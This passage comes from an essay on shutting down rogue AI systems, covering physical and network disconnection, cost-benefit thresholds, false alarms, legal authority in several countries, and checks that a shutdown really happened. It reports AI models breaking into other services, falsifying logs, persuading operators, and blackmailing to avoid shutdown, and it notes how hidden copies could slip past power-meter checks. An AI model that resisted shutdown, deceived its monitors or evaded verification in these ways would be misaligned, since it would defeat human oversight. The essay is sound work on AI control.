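An electromagnetic pulse might also fail to disable the AI system. Long wires pick up the most energy, so power lines are very exposed, while a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold. A data centre could lose its grid supply, start its generators and keep computing while the surrounding towns had no electricity. Vermeer requires that the pulse hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to fight back, which seems very hard to achieve. Where the targets are known, Vermeer would rather cut the power to a cluster of data centres, or even a region.

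Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but difficult, because routing depends on many independent networks, and most of the largest are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use, looks easier to control, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of its entries, so most lookups would still work for about a day after those servers were shut down. A program that has already stored the addresses it needs could connect without looking up names.

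Physically cutting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and several hundred undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private fibre and satellites would still carry some. Even an incomplete cut might slow the spread of large models, since transferring 1 TB takes about nine days at 10 megabits a second. It would do much less to stop copies from coordinating, because short messages need almost no capacity.

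None of these measures removes a copy that is already running. People would still have to find and disconnect the machines, and organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to fight the system with software. Vermeer describes two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would break into computers, rewrite themselves to survive there and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them. The hunter might have an advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to search for machines to run on. But it would have to break into other people's computers, adapt to an intelligent opponent and still obey its owners. Vermeer doubts that it could both adapt in this way and remain obedient. A program that spreads without permission and resists removal would also closely resemble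 the rogue system it was meant to stop.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a system that has spread worldwide, and puts more hope in prevention and in plans that governments agree on in advance. With such plans, many countries could disconnect the machines on their own territory at the same time, so no one country would need to attempt something drastic everywhere. Disconnecting data centres would require up-to-date lists of sites and of people who can reach the breakers at night. Internet providers could block infected home devices or ask customers to unplug them.

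## What does a disconnection cost, and would anyone order it in time?

Cutting the power to a hall that only trains AI models might cost its owner a few million dollars a day. Cutting the power to a large shared site can cost hundreds of millions, mostly to people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Probably no one would order either in time, because the evidence is likely to be poor in the first hour and the person who would give the order often has more to lose from a false alarm than from waiting.

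### Who loses service when a shared site goes dark

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded during work on an uninterruptible power supply at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, starting a fire that burned for nearly 22 hours. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. The deliberate shutdown accounted for 85% of the systems that went offline, so Daejeon is a fair guide to how a last-resort power cut would affect a data centre's other users.

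Most of the people affected were ordinary citizens. Newswav's *South Korea raises cyber threat alert after datacentre fire cripples government services* reported that mobile identity cards stopped working and some hospitals turned away people who had no physical card. Schools couldn't open student records, and a national booking system for crematoria failed. Automatic reporting of infectious diseases also stopped across the country.

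Three days after the fire began, staff had restored only 62 of the 647 systems, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*. So at least 489 of the systems that staff had switched off were still down. The government expected restoring the 96 destroyed systems to take up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Few services could move elsewhere, since only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server at another site, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Recovering from a clean power cut should be quicker than recovering from a fire, but staff would still have hundreds of systems to restart.

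A cloud outage the following month at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in northern Virginia provides better figures for the financial loss. The machines kept their power, but a fault in Amazon's domain name system cut programs off from a widely used database. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and AWS writes that its engineers took 50 minutes to identify the source. Users lost access to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat, the payment service Venmo and many others (SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025)).

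Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. Over the 15-hour outage, that is roughly $33 million to $43 million an hour. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* reports that the risk analysts CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, with about 70,000 organisations affected. Specialists were still that uncertain a week later, so an official can't expect a good estimate during an emergency. The AWS region contains many buildings, so a cut at one site should cost less, though Riddle and O'Brien's *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’* (2025) describes how much of the internet relies on this one cluster.

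A training hall is much cheaper to stop, because few outsiders depend on it from hour to hour. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent, a run on 50,000 of them loses:

50,000 × $3 × 24 hours = $3.6 million a day

Losing half an hour of progress since the last checkpoint adds only $75,000.

### Separate zones for AI computing

An operator can make a cut on a shared site less disruptive, closer to a cut at a training hall, by giving the AI computers their own zone. The zone would have its own breakers, batteries, generators, cooling circuit and outside network links, so that staff could cut all of them and leave the hospital records system next door running. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, points out that a broader cut may cause more collateral damage, and that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting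 a whole data centre.

Dividing a site into separate zones costs money mainly because the zones can't share spare equipment. Suppose a 100 MW site needs 40 generators plus two spares, or 42 in total. If it is split into five 20 MW zones, each zone needs eight generators plus two spares, or 50 across the site. At $2 million per generator, the extra eight cost $16 million, and separate batteries, switchgear and routers would add to that. The total is small compared with the chips in a 100 MW AI site, which would cost well over a billion dollars. The operator also loses some flexibility, because a busy hall can no longer use power or network capacity from an idle one.

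Even with separate wiring, shutting off one zone can disrupt the others if they depend on the same services. The database fault at AWS spread to other AWS services that relied on the database, although they all had electricity. An operator would have to check, for example, that the customer login program doesn't run in the AI zone. Customers can also protect themselves. Those who kept copies of their AWS tables in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late.

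Zones don't help people who use the AI model itself. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. For a business that uses a chatbot to answer customers, that might mean arranging a second supplier or keeping enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to cut when the harm that the cut can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

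probability of serious harm × size of the harm × chance that the cut prevents it > cost of the cut

Suppose a disconnection costs $10 million, the harm would cost $100 million, and disconnecting is certain to prevent it. Staff should disconnect if the probability of harm is above 10%. If disconnecting works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%.

| Situation | Cost of the cut | Possible harm | Chance the cut works | Cut if the probability exceeds |
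|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable cut | $10 million | $100 million | 100% | 10% |
| Unreliable cut | $10 million | $100 million | 50% | 20% |
| Training hall, one day | $3.6 million | $100 million | 100% | 3.6% |
| Shared cloud region | $500 million | $100 million | 100% | Never |
| Shared cloud region, greater harm | $500 million | $10 billion | 100% | 5% |

The costs in the table should include losses to everyone, not just to whoever owns the switch. Zones matter so much because of these costs, since the same evidence can justify disconnecting a training hall but fall far short of justifying disconnecting a whole cloud region.

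A delayed cut prevents less of the harm, because the agent has had more time to spread or finish what it was doing. If the chance that the cut works halves every hour, the 10% threshold becomes 20% after one hour, 40% after two and 80% after three. The case for cutting may therefore weaken while people wait for stronger evidence.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose one happens on one day in 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those days, but also on 1% of ordinary days. The chance that a particular alarm is real is:

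0.001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083, or about 8%

This is below the 10% threshold. The monitor would raise about four alarms a year, so cutting the power every time would cost $40 million a year and prevent about $33 million of harm. Staff would also learn to distrust the alarm, which is probably worse than the financial loss.

Ignoring the alarm would also be a mistake, because staff can first isolate the hall from the network, which is cheaper. Suppose isolation costs $1 million and prevents the harm 80% of the time. At a probability of 8%, it prevents $6.6 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing.

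Staff can then look for independent evidence, such as a traffic meter that shares nothing with the monitor. If this second check confirms 90% of real incidents and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, a positive result raises the probability from 8% to 62%. Whether to go on and cut the power depends on how much more the power cut would achieve than isolation:

probability × $100 million × (1 − 0.8) > $10 million − $1 million

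This holds above 45%, so at 62% they should disconnect. If the meter shows that data is still leaving despite isolation, the comparison with isolation no longer applies and the threshold drops back to 10%.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good values for the real ones, but the calculation can still help identify which inputs matter. In this example, a cheap first step and a second source of evidence improve the outcome far more than a slightly better monitor would.

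### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting for more information is usually sensible if people can later repair any harm done in the meantime, as they can by replacing a stolen password. But they can't recall stolen weights or bring back someone who died because a hospital's systems failed. Cutting power to a training hall is almost entirely reversible at a known price, so staff should lean towards doing it early when the possible harm is irreversible.

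The rule accounts for part of this through the size of the harm. If the harm could reach $10 billion, a cut that costs $10 million is justified when the probability of harm is above 0.1%, so the 8% alarm easily justifies one. But if the harm were human extinction, almost any probability would justify a cut, and the rule would be unhelpful because staff would have to cut at every alarm. It would make more sense not to run such a system until its owner had better evidence that it was safe.

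Disconnection can also cause irreversible harm. If patients depend on computers in the same building, the operator needs to know this before an emergency and weigh the patients' safety when deciding whether to disconnect. Moving those computers to a separate zone is the better solution.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Vermeer's argument about incentives, in the interview with Hall, is that even a switch that was trivial to build might go unused, because shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs. The decision rule makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the company would bear the full $10 million cost of a cut but only a fifth of the $100 million harm, because the victims are other organisations that may never recover their losses. The company's own threshold is then:

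$10 million ÷ ($100 million × 0.2) = 50%

Society's threshold is 10%, so at any probability between that and the company's higher threshold, the company does better by waiting. An engineer on the night shift may need even more convincing, because everyone will know who stopped the run if the alarm is false, while many people will probably share the blame for waiting if it is real.

Companies sometimes stop work at their own expense. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and four other services. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI's new safeguards add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. But it is easier to order a planned pause after the damage has become public than an emergency stop on weak evidence, when nobody outside the company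 knows there is a problem.

OpenAI's rivals didn't follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That may have been true, but competitive pressure gives a company a strong incentive to believe it.

Governments feel the same pressure. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in America (Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). This is a reasonable objection to one country halting AI development for years, but a much weaker one to stopping a particular machine for a day because it is attacking people. A one-day stop would hardly affect the country's position in any race.

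### Falsified evidence, persuasion and dependence

Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people would have to decide when to pull the lever, possibly before they had all the information. They may have very little. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months before the Hugging Face intrusion, apparently without employees knowing.

An AI system could also deliberately make the evidence worse. In a hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent sends the firm falsified logs and presents the payments it collects as consulting fees. A manager who checked only the firm's records might see a system that was making money and causing no trouble. In the decision rule, falsified monitoring lowers people's estimate of the probability of harm without changing the actual probability. Besides independent meters, staff can use complaints from victims, which they should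 treat as alarms even when all internal monitoring looks normal.

A system could also try to persuade the people deciding whether to disconnect it. It might argue that the alarm is false, warn that patients will die if the power goes off, or offer a frightened employee a way to avoid blame. Some of these claims could be true, which makes them harder to dismiss. In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations and persuaded both opponents to release it, but he failed in two of three later attempts. He kept the transcripts private, so the results show little more than that some confident people change their minds.

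Anthropic tested coercion more systematically in a 2025 experiment. It gave models control of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday behaviour. Newer models may also respond differently.

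The number of people who must agree makes a large difference. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of talking any one person out of a cut:

All three must agree: 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, a 66% chance that the cut doesn't happen

Any one of the three can order it: 0.3³ = 0.027, a 2.7% chance that the cut doesn't happen

This assumes that each person decides independently, but an argument that persuades one may well persuade the others. Letting any one person order a disconnection also means more false stops. That seems acceptable for isolating a hall, where a mistake does little harm, but disconnecting a shared site might need two people to agree. Whoever decides should not be in conversation with the system at the time.

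People can come to depend on an AI model without being deceived by it. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many had complained. Nobody's safety depended on GPT-4o, and its replacement was already running. A company would face far more pressure to keep running a model that hospitals, banks and its own engineers used all day. The emergency team may also rely on the model to read logs or write repairs, and OpenAI's monitors are AI models too, so a disconnection in the wrong place could disable the tools needed to understand the incident. Operators can keep a separate set of tools outside the AI zone, preferably including some that use no AI.

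### Settling the decision beforehand

People can remove much of the difficulty by agreeing in advance who may order a disconnection, what evidence they need and how they will be protected if they are wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that this work had barely started. There were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. Detection relied mostly on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking.

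Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to set out escalation procedures, practice them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend reporting channels for employees and protection for whistleblowers. Such protection could also help in an emergency, since an engineer who has seen colleagues punished for raising a concern is unlikely to cut the power. Gruetzemacher found in May 2026 that very little research addressed what to do once a system was out of control.

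There is more agreement on general policies than on emergency triggers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares China's approach with the European Union's code of practice and recent US state laws. It finds all of them converging on frontier safety policies, in which developers set out in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers five warning levels, which rise from normal operation through signs seen only in research to isolated incidents in real use and beyond. Such levels could help a government follow a trend, but the person on duty needs a more specific instruction, such as "isolate the hall if data is leaving and nobody can explain it within ten minutes".

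A written threshold can lead a company to pause. OpenAI's internal policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and in 2026 it paused some work after judging that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level. Axios reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023. Updating an old policy is reasonable, but a company that can rewrite its own threshold can also raise it when it becomes inconvenient.

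The default matters as much as the threshold. Under OpenAI's August rule, an alert that staff can't dismiss in time leads to a pause. This addresses Nitzberg's worry, because nobody has to prove that the danger is real. Someone still has to enforce the rule, though, as the long delay on 20 September showed.

Axios reported that OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would remove the need for a person who might hesitate or have to be persuaded. It is better suited to a software stop that ends one job, where a false alarm does little harm, than to disconnecting a shared site.

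The plan also needs practical information. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest working out where an incident comes from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An operator can work out most of this for its own data halls in an afternoon and keep it on paper.

### Drills

A plan that nobody has practised may fail on its first use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), part of its index of AI companies, assesses whether each company has held a full live emergency drill in the past 12 months and whether it has a written plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a company could meet them without ever physically disconnecting a system.

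The published exercises are discussions. RAND ran its exercise on rogue AI agents four times, but participants only had to recommend a response. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies have made plans for "the day after" a catastrophe, but these deal with the political aftermath. No AI company appears to have published a live test in which staff cut the power or outside network to a data hall running a frontier model, though some may have run one privately.

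A useful drill would start without warning at night, with one false reading on the screens and a colleague playing an AI system that argues against disconnection. The duty officer would have to decide whether to disconnect, and staff would then actually open the breakers of one hall and time each step, including the restart. Stopping 5,000 accelerators for four hours would cost about $60,000 at $3 an hour each, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the $100 million harm in the example. The operator would learn how long its staff take to decide.

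## Who has the legal power to order a disconnection?

The owner of the machines can disconnect them at any time, and the owner of the building often can too. Officials have no clear power to overrule these owners quickly, at least in the United States. Legislators wrote most of the relevant emergency laws for wars, power shortages and crimes, and nobody has tested them on an AI system.

### What the operator's contract allows

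A company that runs its own model in its own data centre needs nobody's permission to turn it off, though it may owe its customers refunds. Contracts matter more when one company owns the building and another owns the servers or the AI system.

Amazon's standard cloud contract lets it suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Colocation contracts commonly let the operator disconnect a customer whose equipment endangers the network or who breaks rules against hacking. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm running a rogue agent in leased space. Once a victim had shown that the attacks came from the firm's racks, the building's operator could probably use such a contract term to disconnect the firm more quickly than a court could order it.

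But the clause gives the operator a right to disconnect, not a duty. An operator that disconnects a customer by mistake may face a claim for damages, while one that waits for a court order is fairly safe from such a claim. Some contracts also require notice and time to fix the problem. To improve on this, an AI developer that licenses a model to another firm could require in the licence that the firm use only data centres whose operators have agreed to cut the power and network at the developer's request, without liability if they act in good faith. Such a clause would have given the developer in the hypothetical case some control.

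The electricity company also has a contract with the site. Utilities can usually disconnect a customer without notice if its equipment is electrically dangerous or disturbs the supply to others. Neither ground applies to a rack that draws a steady 200 kW while its software attacks hospitals.

### Why American officials would be too slow

Colgan and colleagues write that if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to cut the power to an AI system, neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. They identify five ways such an order could fail. Some are practical. For example, the machines may be hard to find, and backup power can keep a site running. Others are legal and institutional, because it is uncertain who may give the order and who has to obey it. Colgan and colleagues think that if the private firms involved refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown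 is through the courts.

Courts can act fairly quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day someone requests it, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it. Judges can also approve search warrants by telephone at night, and a warrant can cover equipment used in a crime.

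The FBI has disconnected data centre customers by seizing servers. In June 2011 its agents raided a hosting company's space in Reston, Virginia, and took three racks of servers. The company said the agents wanted one customer's equipment but also took that of many others, and several unrelated websites went offline. Seizing servers stops them even if the data centre has backup generators, which can keep them running when a utility cuts the power.

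A warrant has two weaknesses in an AI emergency. First, investigators need good reason to believe somebody has committed a crime, and the main American hacking law applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission. If no human intended the break-in, prosecutors would have to find another theory or hope the judge didn't question this one. Second, investigators have to know which machines to seize, and writing an affidavit takes time. I expect many judges would be sympathetic if hospitals were under attack, but getting the warrant would still take hours.

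The federal government also has several emergency powers over electricity, communications and trade, and none of them fits well.

| Power | What it allows | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Ordering temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity | Its purpose is to supply power |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Ordering measures to protect the grid, for 15 days at a time | The President must first find a threat to the grid itself |
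| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing radio stations in a national emergency, and wire facilities in a war or threat of war | Data centres mostly use fibre, which probably counts as wire |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export controls | Restricting who may receive a technology | They don't clearly cover a model that an American company runs for itself |

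The Department of Energy used Section 202(c) to issue its orders on backup generators in the summer of 2026. In October, another emergency order let a power distributor direct large customers to switch to backup supplies, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Like the load-shedding rules in Texas, these orders leave the computers running.

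Section 215A is more promising if the AI system is attacking the grid. Once the President has declared a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can give orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electrical equipment, and these might include an order to disconnect a data centre. The definition of a grid security emergency covers a "malicious act" carried out through electronic communication, so lawyers might argue about whether software can be malicious. An agent that attacked only hospitals and banks would fall outside the definition.

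Under Section 706, the President could close a data centre's backup satellite and mobile links in any national emergency, but could close its main fibre link only during a war or the threat of one.

The President can't fill these gaps by taking over the building. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't given him any. In a catastrophe, a president might act anyway and leave the courts to decide later whether it was legal. The gaps matter more in a smaller emergency, when a utility's lawyers would want to know which law the utility was obeying.

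Local fire officials arguably have a clearer power than the President. The model fire code that many American states and cities have adopted lets them have a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. The code is meant for hazards such as gas leaks and faulty wiring, so using it against harm that travels over a network would require a new legal argument.

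In June 2026 the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* gives the date as 12 June. Lieu and Moran were promoting a new law, so they had a reason to make the old one look clumsy. Still, the episode shows that a government can get a cooperative company to withdraw a model without physically disconnecting anything. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the company refused or couldn't stop the system.

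### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Lieu introduced on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a specific power to order a shutdown. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would have to update these definitions every year.

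Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of the following would count, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
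- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by weakening its own safety rules or getting hold of its own weights

The last two need no deaths or damage, so the department could act fairly early. But to use the emergency power, it would have to determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill mentions credible risk only among the things the department should consider when it writes its rules, although one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe.

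Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would then carry it out, preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would check that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

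After a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that took in $50 billion a year from its models, or about $137 million a day, might choose to pay the $20 million rather than comply. The department could then ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge could order the company to comply.

The bill doesn't mention breakers, batteries, generators or network cables, though the department could perhaps set requirements for some of these in its rules. The bill also excuses a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of finding it. That is a long time to leave an off-switch broken, though it is reasonable for a late form.

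The larger problem is whom the bill leaves out.

| Case | Would the emergency power apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's public model starts attacking critical infrastructure | Yes | The company and the incident both meet the definitions |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Doubtful | The intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model |
| OpenAI's research model leaves its training environment, September 2026 | Doubtful | The company wasn't offering the model to customers |
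| Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical firm | Probably not | A mid-sized firm may earn too little, and the building's operator isn't covered |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out the difficulty with the Hugging Face case, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. One could argue that the test ended when the models reached somebody else's computers. It would be better for Congress to settle this in the text than for lawyers to argue it during an incident. The fourth case is harder to fix because the person nearest the breaker works for a company that doesn't operate any AI system. Adding data centre operators to the definition would help a good deal.

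Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more broadly for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism seems right about this bill, which would settle who gives the order but do little about the generators.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the switch itself would be the danger. An attacker who could trigger a shutdown might take down services that people depend on. This is a serious objection to a button in Washington connected to every data centre, but under the bill the Secretary would instead send an order to the company, whose own staff would act on it. The staff would need a reliable way to tell a real order from a forged one, which the bill doesn't provide.

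At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted a vote before that Congress ended in early January. If there is no vote by then, the bill lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a better position to push it, since Broadband Breakfast reports that the caucus chair is the fourth-ranking post in a party that will control the House.

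Other proposals are less developed or aim at something else. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators of both parties expected nothing to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Blocking a release is useful, but it doesn't stop a system that is already running, and overriding state laws could remove some of the states' means of requiring an off-switch.

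### The British proposal

The most detailed proposal for physical disconnection comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP in the UK Parliament. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

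The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life, so the minister could act before the harm occurred.

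Sobel's amendment covers the practical details much better than the American bill. Data centres used for AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order and keep a secure channel for receiving it. They would also have to hold regular emergency exercises, giving a legal basis to drills that companies seldom publish. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If the minister believed somebody was committing this crime or was about to, officials could close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The minister would also publish guidance for planning authorities, so councils could raise the matter before construction began.

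It has a gap similar to the American one, because it covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A research model that no customer can use might not be covered, even if it were attacking a power station.

As of 3 June 2026, Parliament's page showed that the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. In September, the government objected to a kill switch on the grounds that Britain would still be exposed to American systems. That objection doesn't fully answer the case for the amendment, which concerns machines in British buildings. Some of those machines may well run American models, and under the amendment a British minister could stop them without asking the US government. The government is right that the power wouldn't extend to a data centre in Virginia.

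British ministers already have some relevant powers. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have the regulator Ofcom suspend a network provider's service to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that can authorise taking or destroying property, though they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. The cybersecurity bill as introduced also gave ministers a general power to direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, when a compromised system threatened national security. Sobel's amendment may therefore matter more for the wiring and rehearsals that would make an order work than for the power to give one.

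### Rules in Europe, California and China

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and the system must "come to a halt in a safe state". This resembles the controlled stop in factory standards. A software button would satisfy the article. "High-risk" refers to listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure, so a general-purpose agent isn't covered merely because it is powerful. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

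Another part of the Act lets the Commission require providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine providers that don't comply. Withdrawal takes a model off the European market, but it doesn't necessarily stop the provider from running it internally or outside Europe.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", including of the training itself. Owners of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. This requirement would have covered the colocation operator, whom the federal bill leaves out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public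 a false sense of security.

In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also gives some protection to employees who report dangers. The law doesn't require an off-switch or let the state order a shutdown. It makes officials more likely to hear about an incident, but the 15-day deadline is too long to help while the incident is happening.

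China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This is a software stop aimed at content. China's Cybersecurity Law goes further by allowing the authorities, with the approval of the State Council (the country's cabinet), to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order. They could presumably use this power to isolate a data centre. The law has no provisions on AI systems that resist shutdown or on cutting a site's power, though state ownership of the main grid companies would make an order to cut power easier to enforce.

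| Rule | Who must be able to stop the system | Can officials order a stop? | Does it require hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Large AI companies | Yes | No |
| Sobel's amendment (proposed) | Data centre operators | Yes | Yes, whatever an order needs |
| EU AI Act | Providers and overseers of high-risk systems | They can have a model withdrawn from the market | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Large developers and cluster owners | Only by going to court | Not specifically |
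| SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No | No |
| Chinese rules (in force) | Providers, for illegal content | Yes, for networks in an area | No |

### Checking that another country has shut down

No government can lawfully order a disconnection in another country, so a shutdown across borders would need an international agreement. Each country would want proof that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how states could check this.

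Power draw is the simplest evidence that a site has stopped work. Once idle, a 100 MW site should draw only a little power for lighting, security and some cooling. Inspectors have to measure the power from any generators and power plants on the site as well as from the grid. They could also compare the readings with satellite images of the heat leaving the roof.

A meter is much better at detecting training than a few hidden copies. Suppose the remaining load is 2 MW and inspectors can account for it to within 5%, or 100 kW. An accelerator in one of NVIDIA's 2026 racks draws about 3.2 kW, so the uncertainty could conceal:

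100 kW ÷ 3.2 kW = about 31 accelerators

That is useless for training a frontier model but enough to run seven copies of a model with a trillion weights.

Unplugged servers are easier to check. Inspectors can see that the trays are away from the busbar and the cables are gone. They can then put numbered seals on the racks, and the seals will break if anyone reconnects the servers. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and tamper-resistant cameras like this. Cameras would monitor the breakers and doors between visits. Two governments could also each put a padlock on the same breaker, so that neither could close it alone.

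Inspectors needn't look at every rack. Suppose a site has 700 racks and its owner secretly keeps 30 of them working. If the inspectors open 70 at random, the chance that they miss all 30 is roughly:

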